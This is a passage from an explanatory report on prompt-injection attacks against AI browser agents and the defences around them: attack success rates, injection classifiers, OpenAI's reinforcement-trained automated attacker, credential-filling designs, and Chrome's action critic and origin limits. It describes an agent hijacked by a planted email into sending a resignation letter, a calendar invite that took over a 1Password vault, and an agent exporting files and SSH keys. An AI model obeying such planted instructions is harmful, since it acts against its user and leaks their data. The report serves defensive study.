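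In November, Anthropic switched to its harder test, in which an adaptive attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic tested each model without safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with improved safeguards.

| Attack success rate | Model alone | August safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
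| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards, which had roughly halved the attack success rate on the fixed test cases, made little difference in this test. For Opus 4.5, they stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that succeeded without them. The two tests differ in several ways, but an attacker who could adapt seems to have got around most of the safeguards Anthropic had built for the pilot.

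The improved safeguards cut the attacks' success rate by at least 80% for every model. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four, was much harder to hijack with them than Opus 4.5 was without them, so in this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the guidance that Claude receives after an alarm, so the reduction reflects both changes. It did not publish a false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless pages now trigger a warning.

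The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, but an attacker can try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some attacks worked within a few attempts while others almost never worked.

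Anthropic says human researchers still find more creative attacks than automated systems do, so a skilled person might do better than its test attacker. Tests also go out of date. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from an evaluation first developed for the pilot worked on three newer Claude models, even without classifiers.

### BrowseSafe's training data and scores

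Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's test. Perplexity released BrowseSafe along with its data, so other researchers can check its results.

Zhang and colleagues designed 14,719 sample pages using 100,000 anonymized records of tool output from a browser agent with millions of users. They used 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing. For each page, they took text from a real website, removed personal details and wrapped the text in realistic page code. Then they added harmless elements that resemble attacks and, in the malicious samples, an attack. They hid some attacks in the page's code and had a language model work others into the visible text to match the page's subject.

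The harmless lookalikes are included because legitimate sites also contain hidden content, such as security tokens in forms and invisible text for screen readers. Zhang and colleagues found that, without such examples, a model just memorized the vocabulary of attacks. Existing models were also less accurate on pages with lookalikes. Across more than 20 models, accuracy averaged 90.2% on pages with none and 81.2% on pages with three.

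Zhang and colleagues made BrowseSafe by further training Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on these pages. Qwen3 uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which keeps it fast. On the test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of attacks (its recall), and 97.8% of its alarms were correct (its precision). OpenAI's GPT-5 caught between 79% and 82% of attacks, depending on its settings. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 caught about 87%, but a quarter of its alarms were false. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller model built for this purpose, caught about 22%.

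The comparison favors BrowseSafe because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. They also trained versions of BrowseSafe with part of the collection held back, then tested them on unfamiliar material. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.905 in the standard test, 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar kinds of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page. Attackers may therefore have more success putting attacks in new parts of a page than inventing new kinds of attack.

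Accuracy also depends on how an attack is worded. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared were about 85% accurate on attacks that used blunt commands, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and about 75% accurate on attacks disguised as normal content. Almost all of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were blunt, so classifiers may do well against what is on the web today and worse against attackers who disguise their instructions. The hidden sentence in the train review is a disguised attack because it presents the theft of card details as a routine identity check.

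False alarms are also a bigger problem for BrowseSafe than its 97.8% precision suggests. At its intended false positive rate of 1%, a task with 50 harmless pages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 15% for Operator's monitor. BrowseSafe's published scores imply a rate closer to 1.7% on the test pages, which would raise the chance to about 58%. Ordinary pages contain fewer lookalikes than the test pages, so the real figure may be lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest passing borderline cases to a slower, more capable model, which could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

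Outside testers have since got attacks past BrowseSafe, as TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) reports.

### OpenAI's automated attacks on Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. According to Tech Digest, security researchers quickly demonstrated weaknesses involving instructions hidden in documents, such as Google Docs. OpenAI built a model to find such attacks before outsiders did.

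OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how this automated attacker works. The attacker writes an instruction to plant and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the instruction. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the instruction and can repeat the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, so it improved by being rewarded for success.

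The record gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result, because it shows where the agent's reasoning became hesitant or suspicious. Outside attackers lack this information because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker sent the user an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, took the instructions as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

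OpenAI says that other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies its human testers had not found. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human testers were consistently better than automated ones at finding attacks. Both may be right, because the two companies were describing different systems and OpenAI's automated attacker had privileged access to its target.

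OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the successful attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of attacks to test and improve its monitors and to improve the safety instructions in the model's context. The resignation letter shows that such an attack was possible, but OpenAI published no attack success rate for Atlas before or after the update, so it is unclear how often one would have worked or how much safer the new version is.

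OpenAI has continued to use this method. Training its later attacker, GPT-Red, took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, and OpenAI credits GPT-Red with making GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model up to that point.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. An agent can meet planted text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page, and attackers will adapt to each new defense. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) described the risks as "a feature not a bug". David C similarly argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

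To reduce the remaining risk, OpenAI advised Atlas users to give the agent narrow tasks, check its confirmation requests carefully and use logged-out mode for tasks that don't require an account. In that mode, even if the model and every monitor miss an attack, an agent that obeys a planted email telling it to send a resignation letter can't do so, because it isn't logged in to the user's email account.

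## October 2025 to September 2026: filling passwords out of the model's sight

Logged-out mode protects accounts by keeping the agent out of them, but some tasks, such as buying a ticket through the user's account, require the agent to log in. In early 2025, the user could take over and type the password or, less safely, tell it to the agent. From October 2025, 1Password, Google and Meta introduced systems in which separate software supplies the password and the model never receives it.

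### Ways past a login page

The easiest way to let an agent log in is to put the password in the prompt. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) explains that an agent stops at a login page and waits for a person, so users hand over the password to keep the task going. Copies then end up in prompts and logs, where they are hard to track or revoke. The password also stays in the model's context while the agent reads other pages, and an attacker could plant an instruction on any of them telling the agent to reveal it.

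The alternatives differ in who enters the password and in how much they ask of the user.

| Method | What enters the password | Can the model see it? | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The agent | Yes | Include it in the request |
| Takeover | The user | Not while the user is typing, in ChatGPT agent | Come to the browser and type it |
| Placeholder | The harness | Not in the task text, but possibly in a screenshot | Store it beforehand |
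| Password manager | The manager's browser extension | Not if the fill works as designed | Approve the login |

The agent can also skip the login page if it starts with a browser profile or a file of cookies from an earlier login. This keeps the password out of the task, but the cookie file needs as much protection as a password.

### Placeholders in Browser Use

A placeholder is a harmless name that stands in for a secret. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* describes an older design in which the developer gives the harness a list where "x_user" stands for the real username and "x_pass" for the real password. The model's task is then to log in to example.com as x_user with the password x_pass. The model replies with an action to type "x_pass" into the password field, and the harness swaps in the real password before typing. The harness also filters the real values out of any text it sends back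 to the model.

The filter works only on text. If the site displays what the agent has typed, a screenshot will show it to the model, so Browser Use told developers to turn screenshots off. Turning them off is a drawback on sites whose layout is hard to follow from the text alone.

A model can give away a password it doesn't know. In the simplest version of the old design, the secrets worked on every website, so a hijacked agent could have typed "x_pass" into an attacker's form and the harness would have replaced it with the real password. Developers could prevent this by tying each secret to particular sites.

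Browser Use's *Sensitive data* describes the current design, which makes that check more exact. The model receives only the names of the secrets and calls a function to type a secret into the page. If the developer has tied the secret to a site, the function first looks up the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes. A frame is a page embedded in another page, such as an advert or a card form. The function gets the address from the browser, because the page's own code could report a false one, and types nothing if it can't establish the address.

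Checking the frame matters most at a checkout. In Browser Use's example, a shop's card fields come from a separate payment company. Permission to type a secret on the shop's site doesn't extend to the payment company's frame or to an advert on the same page, so the developer has to add the payment company by name. Permission does cover all subdomains of an approved host, so Browser Use advises developers to name the narrowest host that works.

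For logins with a second factor, the developer can store the seed, the secret from which an app calculates its six-digit codes. The function types only the current code, which is sensible because a leaked code soon expires, while someone with the seed could keep generating new ones.

Browser Use also lets the model write and run code, which makes a secret harder to hide. The software replaces the secret with its name in whatever the code returns to the model, even when the secret is reversed or in one of several common encodings. But code can disguise a short text in too many other ways for any filter to list.

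Browser Use warns developers that the feature "is not a sandbox". The secrets are in the same process that runs the model's code, so the code can read them. It can also read a password from the field after the function has typed it. Anyone with the link to a cloud browser's live view can watch the typing. Placeholders are therefore good at keeping passwords from accumulating by accident in prompts and task records, but they are much weaker against a hijacked agent that searches for the password.

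### 1Password in a remote browser

Many people already use a password manager, which keeps their passwords in a separate program. On 8 October 2025, 1Password released an early version of Secure Agentic Autofill for Browserbase, which rents remote browsers to agent developers. Browserbase argued when announcing the partnership that people can't be expected to maintain a second set of credentials just for agents.

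When the agent needs to log in, it notifies 1Password, which finds the matching login and prompts the user to approve it. A user with two Amazon accounts can choose which one to use in the prompt. According to Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents*, the prompt can appear on a phone or a computer, so the user doesn't have to go to the agent's browser, as they would in a takeover. Once the user approves, 1Password's extension in the remote browser fills in the login.

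1Password encrypts the password all the way from the user's device to Browserbase's computer, using a protocol based on Noise, a published framework for secure channels. Only the approving device and the extension in the remote browser can read it.

The encryption has to end there, because the login page needs the actual password. For a moment the password is readable in a browser on Browserbase's machine, so the user has to trust Browserbase much as a ChatGPT user trusts OpenAI during a takeover. Browserbase promises that the credentials don't appear in its logs. Wang claims only that the design minimizes the number of places where they can be seen.

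Browserbase's *Introduction* to using 1Password also describes a method for developers, in which the developer's program fetches the login from a vault through a service account, an account meant for software. This keeps passwords out of the source code, but the program still receives the password, as it does with placeholders.

### The Comet attack

A password manager in the user's own browser raises a different problem because the agent uses the same browser. When 1Password brought its extension to Perplexity's Comet browser, it told users that the extension fills in credentials itself and doesn't expose them to the language model.

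In March 2026 the security company Zenity showed a way around this protection. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that a manipulated invitation led Comet's agent to take over a 1Password account. By default, 1Password's extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to 1Password's website, and the agent could use that access as it could any other signed-in session.

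The attack used the signed-in session of the password manager itself, probably the most valuable session in the browser. It doesn't contradict 1Password's assurance, which was about how the extension fills in a login.

According to Zenity, Perplexity fixed the problem in its Comet browser before the disclosure, and 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in the browser, not in its own product. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Comet followed the attacker's instructions, but locking the vault would have reduced the damage.

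1Password had already publicly warned about agents that act with the user's permissions. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, announced a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to 1Password's website, but users had to find it and switch it on. The Decoder noted that some fixes were optional, which left the default configuration exposed.

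### One login through 1Password for Claude

On 16 July 2026, 1Password released an integration with Claude that addresses both password filling and the danger of an unlocked extension. Cohen and Culea (2026) call it a "zero-exposure architecture" in *1Password for Claude*. Anthropic otherwise prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data in Chrome, but the integration lets it log in without handling the password.

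A security page by 1Password gives the most detailed account, with enough information to follow one login from start to finish. Suppose the user asks Claude to buy the train ticket to Edinburgh, and Claude reaches the ticket site's login page.

**Checking the app.** The Claude desktop app must already be paired with the 1Password desktop app. During pairing, 1Password checks the app with the Mac's code-signing system, which shows who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. To pass, the app needs a valid signature, a place on 1Password's list of trusted partners and a link to Anthropic's verified developer account. Without this check, any program on the computer could pose as Claude. The user confirms the pairing once for each 1Password account.

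**Issuing session keys.** Pairing doesn't release any passwords. Each time Claude starts a new agent session, 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session. Claude's browser extension passes requests to 1Password's extension, and any other extension could try to send one too, so every request must include proof that it comes from a holder of the keys. The keys also keep sessions apart, so if the user approves the ticket login in one session, a second session that is summarizing forum posts can't use that login.

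Claude's request names the site and can include a short reason. 1Password treats both as untrusted, since a hijacked agent might be passing on an attacker's words. It uses them only to search for matching logins and shows them to the user as plain text, which can't imitate 1Password's buttons. But plain text can still contain a false story. Operator once repeated an attacker's story about a survey in its own confirmation question, and a user who skims 1Password's prompt could be misled in the same way.

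When an agent requests a login, the 1Password desktop app shows the user the request with a matching login already selected. The user can approve it with a fingerprint, pick another login or refuse. A normal autofill menu appears within the web page, where a malicious site can cover it with something deceptive. The desktop prompt appears outside the page, and an agent that can only click in the browser can't approve it. Each approval covers only the selected logins and the current session.

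The desktop app sends the login details to 1Password's browser extension through a relay on the same Mac. The app and the extension verify each other and encrypt everything they send each other, so the relay can't read or change it. Unlike the Browserbase system, this one doesn't send the password over the internet until it's used to log in.

The extension keeps the login in memory, encrypted with keys from that session, and never writes it to disk. It destroys the copy when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The time limit is there because Claude could crash before sending the signal, and many people leave their browser open for days. 1Password doesn't explain why it chose nine hours. The limit doesn't affect how long the ticket site keeps the user logged in.

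The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with it. If Claude had obeyed the hidden instruction in the train review and opened the attacker's page, it could have requested the ticket password there, and a careless user might have approved. The extension still wouldn't have filled it in. The check compares addresses, so the page's wording doesn't affect it.

By default, the extension matches addresses fairly loosely. 1Password says it can suggest a login saved for auth.example.com on support.example.com. This helps when a company uses several addresses, but it would also help an attacker who gained control of one of them. The extension is stricter about embedded frames. 1Password says it won't fill in a login if the frame's own address doesn't match, even if the login then fails.

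While the 1Password extension fills in a login, Claude stops reading and tracking the page. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude can't filter sensitive content out of its screenshots. A screenshot taken at the wrong moment could therefore put the username, the one-time code or a password left visible by a badly designed field into the conversation. Claude's software presumably carries out the pause, so this step depends on Anthropic as well as 1Password.

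1Password also presses the login button and checks that the site has accepted the submission, so the browser has sent the form by the time Claude resumes. If Claude did this itself, it would have to look at a page that still contained the password.

Login pages follow no common standard, so automatic submission sometimes fails. When it does, 1Password clears every field it filled and then reports the failure. This avoids a weakness of user takeover, where a user who gives back control too early can leave a readable card number on the page.

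Claude is told whether the login succeeded and can list the approved logins by title, username and website. Cohen and Culea write that Claude never sees the vault item. That is true of the secret parts, but Claude does see the username. 1Password also gives the user a record of each release in the login's usage history.

The integration can also fill in one-time codes that 1Password generates. If the ticket site emails its code instead, the user would have to take over, or the agent would have to open the mailbox, which would again expose it to the risk of instructions planted in emails.

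### Why 1Password hides its own buttons

1Password's normal autofill fills in a login only after the user clicks. The click is meant to show that a person wants to log in to the site. An agent that controls the browser can click too, so the click no longer proves this.

While an agent controls a tab, 1Password's Agentic Mode removes the extension's suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page. The agent can then get a login only if the user approves its request. According to Cohen and Culea, the mode also works for people who haven't connected 1Password to Claude, and for some other agents. It starts when a "compatible" agent takes over, so it may not protect against one that 1Password doesn't recognize.

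The user also loses the buttons, and 1Password's setup instructions say that users can't log in to other websites with the extension while Claude is in control unless they close Claude's tab group. But the security page says the mode applies only to the tab that the agent controls, so it isn't clear how much of the browser the mode affects.

The integration runs only on Macs and doesn't yet support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key. Logins that use "Sign in with Google" may also fail. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the integration can't fill in credit cards or personal details either. At the ticket site's payment page, the agent would therefore need a card already saved on the site, or the user would have to take over.

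### Google Password Manager in Chrome

Google makes both the browser and the password manager, so its agent doesn't need to connect two companies' products. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) explains that the agent asks the user to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

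This is similar to what 1Password does, but Google gives far less detail. Parker doesn't say whether the agent stops looking at the page while Chrome fills in the password, or what happens to the password if the login fails. The model could have "no direct access" to the stored passwords and still see a filled field later. Chrome may well prevent that, but the published description doesn't include enough detail to tell.

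The arrangement also puts more trust in one company, because in Chrome Google is responsible for the model, the browser, the passwords and the confirmation. That leaves fewer connections to attack, but no other company checks the request. With 1Password for Claude, the company that stores the password is separate from the one that runs the agent, and a fault in the agent doesn't give the agent access to the vault.

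### Muse's credential store

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026. Muse has its own browser in a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated on Meta's servers, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It may have to log in when nobody is available to approve a password, so Meta stores the credentials with the agent.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), anything the user shares, including passwords typed into the browser, goes into secure storage. Muse can then use the passwords without seeing them. OpenAI, by contrast, promised not to keep what users typed during takeover. Muse users don't have to log in again later, but a lasting copy of their password stays on a computer that Meta runs.

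In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta's own technical account, Sheasha (2026) starts from the assumption that the agent "may be under attack". The virtual machine has two parts. One is a container, a closed-off environment where the agent reads pages, runs code and keeps its files. The other holds the security services and the user's more sensitive data. Full administrator rights inside the container give no special rights outside it, and Meta has removed a privilege that would let programs inspect other programs' memory. Browser Use, by comparison, keeps its secrets in the same process as the model's code.

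AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* describes how the agent can use a password it can't read. A separate program holds the real passwords and access tokens, and the agent works with stand-ins called surrogates. The real credential replaces the surrogate only when the request is sent to the internet. Sentinel, the program that controls Muse's outgoing traffic, has to approve the request.

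Browser Use puts the real password into the page, where a screenshot or the model's code can capture it. If Muse handles web passwords as AI Central describes, the page contains only the surrogate, which is useless to a hijacked agent that reads the field. The software that swaps in the real password would presumably have to read and alter traffic that browsers normally encrypt, so a flaw in it would be serious. Some websites also scramble a password before sending it, which could prevent the swap from working.

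Muse handles payments in a similar way. Link, a payment service from Stripe, creates a single-use card number, so the real card details stay hidden. This is stronger protection than a surrogate for a password, because a thief can't reuse the card number after the purchase, whereas a website normally accepts the same password repeatedly.

Users still have to trust Meta. SiliconANGLE reports that company policy forbids staff from looking inside a user's machine, but that Meta vice president David Singleton acknowledged to Wired that the company technically could. Meta plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key. It has also promised 1Password support so that Muse can use logins people already have.

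### Vendors' claims and outside tests

Nearly everything known about these systems comes from the companies that built them. The descriptions of 1Password for Claude are detailed enough to criticize, but they contain no attack success rate and no count of failed logins or leaked passwords. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* concluded at the launch that the product's resistance to prompt injection "remains to be seen". The article also quotes Joe Supan, CNET's expert on password managers, who was normally wary of giving an agent this kind of access but thought the safeguards looked good, especially the fingerprint for each login. His opinion of the design doesn't replace testing it against attacks.

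Zenity carried out an attack on Comet with an older version of 1Password's extension. The attack is good evidence that an agent could abuse an unlocked vault, but it doesn't show whether Agentic Mode prevents such abuse. The mode hides the extension's buttons, while the Comet attack also relied on automatic sign-in to 1Password's website, which is controlled by a separate setting.

Google tests Chrome's agent with automated attacks, prioritizing those that could leak credentials, but hasn't published the success rates. It pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user of Muse, and up to $300,000 for other reports. Such rewards may help uncover flaws, but they are little help in judging a product's safety until the companies publish what researchers found.

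James (2026), an outsider, describes in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* asking the agent to pack up all the files it could see in its container and send them to a Google Drive account. The result was 6.8 gigabytes of files, including system files, internal documentation, memory files, logs and SSH key files, which programs use to log in to other computers.

The export shows that Muse could read a large amount of material, including some keys, and send it out on request. James didn't show that Muse had escaped from its container. The export also doesn't prove that any of the user's passwords leaked, and it is compatible with Meta's claim that the real credentials are stored elsewhere. But keeping passwords in a separate store doesn't protect the other secrets an agent can access, such as its notes about the user.

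Meta also describes these risks differently to different readers. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* counted 39 uses of the words "risk", "attack", "attacker", "mistake", "untrusted" and "prompt injection" in the engineering account Meta published at launch, and none in its consumer announcement. A user who read only the announcement would learn that Muse can't see passwords, but not that Meta expects attacks from web pages.

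### What hiding the password leaves exposed

1Password publishes a list of risks that it accepts. One is a compromised computer, on which an attacker who can already run programs as the user can interfere with the desktop app, the extension or the browser. The attacker may not need the password, since malware can steal session cookies after login.

Another is the Claude app. 1Password checks the app's identity when the two programs pair, then relies on it to describe its sessions accurately. If someone compromised the app later, it could send false requests. Each one would still need the user's approval, so the protection would depend on the user noticing something wrong.

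The website also receives the real password. Once 1Password has filled in the form, any script on the page can read the password, including one that an attacker has added to a legitimate site. The same thing can happen when a person types the password. Address matching can't prevent this because the site is the right one. Using a different password for each site would limit the damage to one account.

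The largest gap comes after a successful login. text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* compares a similar mistake to hiring a doorkeeper who never lets go of the only key to an apartment but opens the door for anyone who asks, so the apartment is unsafe even though nobody can steal the key. 1Password does ask the user for approval before filling a password, but that approval doesn't limit what the agent may do once it is logged in.

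Bitwarden, a rival password manager, similarly argues in *Browser WebMCP and credential security for AI agents* that security teams should worry less about whether agents hold credentials than about whether they can act beyond their intended scope.

The website often can't help either, because it has no reliable way to tell the agent from the user. According to Meta's engineering account, Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity. A password login on an ordinary website usually lets the agent do everything the user can. Some services offer a separate interface for software, with narrower permissions. When Muse connects to email this way, for example, the user can let it read messages but not send them.

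## October 2025 to June 2026: limits on where a signed-in agent may act

A website usually can't tell an agent from its user, so limits on a signed-in agent have to come from the browser or the software around the model. From October 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each restricted which sites an agent could open or which of the user's logins it could use. Google's design for Chrome went furthest, but the first version left out part of it.

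### How agents get around the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops a script on one site from reading or changing another site's pages. This is why someone can keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious site in the next. The test for a shared origin is strict. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists www.example.com and example.com as different origins, along with the HTTP and HTTPS versions of the same page. Chrome adds site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes so that a bug in one page is less likely to expose another site's data.

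These protections control scripts. They don't stop a person from copying an account number from a bank's page and pasting it into another tab, because the person has chosen to do it. An agent can copy data in the same way without the user choosing to. Text from the bank's page stays in the model's context when the agent moves to another site, and a page there can contain an instruction to type that text into a form. No script on one site has accessed the other, so the browser has nothing to block.

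*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This is much weaker protection than a browser normally provides, because a browser applies the policy to every script regardless of the page's wording, while some attacks in Anthropic's November 2025 test succeeded against even the best-protected model.

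### Logged-out mode and Edge's site lists

The simplest limit is to take away the agent's logins, as OpenAI's Atlas browser did in its logged-out mode. In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the agent could read personalized pages only after they switched it to the logged-in state, which is consistent with OpenAI's description. Atlas then kept that setting, so a user who switched it for one task and forgot to switch it back would have left the agent signed in for the next.

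*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, recommended a similar separation for all such browsers. The agent's tools would run in a separate browser that can't read or change the user's cookies, history or stored data. The drawback is that many people want an agent because it can use their accounts. They could log in again inside the separate browser, which is less convenient but exposes only the accounts they choose.

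On 23 October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Actions in Edge, which lets its assistant Copilot control the user's own browser but restricts which sites it can visit. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), the default Balanced Mode allows the agent onto a curated list of sites, and the user can approve others. In Strict Mode, the user has to approve every site. SmartScreen, Edge's filter for scams and malware, blocks known bad sites, and the agent can't click past the warning as a person might. Microsoft can also add a site to a global blocklist within hours.

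A second model checks whether the agent has drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, it flags that Wikipedia may be irrelevant to the request and prompts the user to choose whether to continue. The agent also prompts the user before continuing in sensitive contexts such as email, banking and health. These checks depend on the user's judgement, unlike the SmartScreen blocks.

Microsoft also turned off some of the browser's features while the agent is running. The agent can't use saved passwords or other form-fill data, download files, change Edge's settings, or give a site permission to use the camera.

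Microsoft's list of restrictions doesn't include cookies. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Copilot in Edge a few months later, it could read pages as the signed-in user saw them. It could only read, not click, so the result isn't direct evidence about Actions. But if Actions works the same way, excluding saved passwords doesn't protect an account that is already signed in.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

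Google published its design in December 2025 and began launching the feature, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. A version of Gemini, which Google calls the planner, reads the pages and chooses each action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a way of marking page content so that the model prioritizes the user's instructions. Parker still calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages. The rest of the design assumes an attacker may have taken control of the planner.

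The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives information about the action but none of the page's unfiltered content. If it vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try something else. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user. The critic is an action classifier, like the one Anthropic uses in its Chrome extension.

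Google based the critic partly on CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Trail of Bits explains that CaMeL uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, while the other reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Chrome has less separation because its planner still reads the web and only the critic is isolated. The planner can therefore respond more easily to an unexpected page, but the critic has to judge proposals that an attacker may have influenced.

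The isolation also has a gap. If the description of the planner's chosen action includes text to be typed, an attacker's words could reach the critic that way. Parker claims only that a web page can't poison the critic "directly", and doesn't list what the description contains.

The critic may also miss an attack that stays close to the user's goal. If a user asks for a train ticket and a planted review leads the planner to choose a £58 train over a £52 one, the request gives the critic little basis for rejecting the click.

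### Origin sets and the gate for new sites

The critic judges one action at a time. Google's other main addition, Agent Origin Sets, limits which websites the agent can access during a task. The agent may read content from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set.

Parker mentions an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. If the recipe site were read-only and the supermarket read-writable, the agent could copy the ingredients into the supermarket's search box but couldn't post a comment on the recipe site. The user's mailbox would be in neither set, so a planted instruction to search it should fail, even if the user is signed in.

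The limit also applies within a page. If a recipe page contains an advert in a frame from another origin, and that origin isn't in either set, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model. The model therefore can't follow instructions in the advert or repeat private data from the frame, and the browser can enforce this without relying on the model's judgement.

Before the planner opens a site outside the sets, a gate, which is a variant of the critic, checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser to a new origin. Like the critic, the gate doesn't read untrusted pages. The planner can use pages the user has shared with it, but it can't add an origin without the gate's approval.

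An agent can leak data just by opening a page, because the site's server receives the full web address. A hijacked planner could write an address that contains the user's phone number. Chrome therefore has a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which are unlikely to include an address with someone's phone number added.

The sets limit where data can go, but they don't control every transfer between approved sites. If a task requires both a mailbox and a public forum, the agent can read the mailbox and write to the forum. The critic and the user's confirmations then have to stop the agent from posting a private message there.

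### Sensitive sites and the page classifier

Chrome also checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It asks again before the agent signs in with Google Password Manager. The agent "will try to" pause for permission, or ask the user to finish the step, before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action. Parker's cautious wording is sensible because the agent has to recognize that a button completes a purchase, which requires judgement that comparing an address with a list does not.

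Chrome's classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works out its next step, as Perplexity's BrowseSafe does. If the classifier finds content that deliberately targets the model, Chrome blocks actions based on it. Chrome's existing scam detection also stays active, because a page can defraud a person without containing any instructions for an AI.

### One allowed action and one vetoed action

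In the train booking example, the agent finds the £52 train on the ticket site and the planner proposes selecting it. The page classifier has found nothing suspicious on the results page. The ticket site is in the read-writable set because the task is to buy a ticket there. The critic compares the proposed click with the user's request and approves it. Chrome then selects the train and adds the step to a work log that the user can read.

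Next, the agent opens the page with the travellers' reviews, one of which contains the hidden instruction to verify the passenger at a linked address. The classifier may detect the instruction, and Chrome then prevents the planner from acting on it. If the classifier misses it and the planner proposes opening the link, the critic checks the proposal without access to the review, so the official-sounding explanation can't affect its decision. The critic receives only a request for a train ticket and a proposal to visit an unrelated site, and it vetoes the visit. The planner receives the feedback and returns to the booking.

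If the critic wrongly approved the visit, the gate for new origins would still have to accept the site, but the gate is a variant of the critic and might well make the same mistake. The rule on addresses works differently and could block the link if the attacker's page isn't publicly known.

Legitimate bookings can be hard for the gate to classify, because many shops send the customer to a payment company at another origin, and the customer's bank may then open its own page. The gate has to allow these pages and still block an attacker's site with a name that sounds like a payment company. If it is too strict, bookings fail at the last step. Parker acknowledges that Google couldn't get this balance right without seeing how the limits interfered with people's tasks.

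### The parts that Chrome switched on

For that reason, Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable origins. That version limited where the agent could click and type, but not what it could read, so text in an embedded advert could still reach the planner.

Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes the code that decides whether the agent's tab may move to another page. In a copy from the first half of 2026, the checks run in this order:

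1. Chrome looks for a company policy on the address. If an administrator has explicitly allowed or blocked it, the decision ends there.
2. Chrome consults a fixed safety list, which can also allow or block the move.
3. If neither settles the matter and the new page has the same origin as the current one, Chrome opens it.
4. For a different origin, Chrome checks the list of sensitive sites. If the site is on the list and the user hasn't already approved it, Chrome asks the user.
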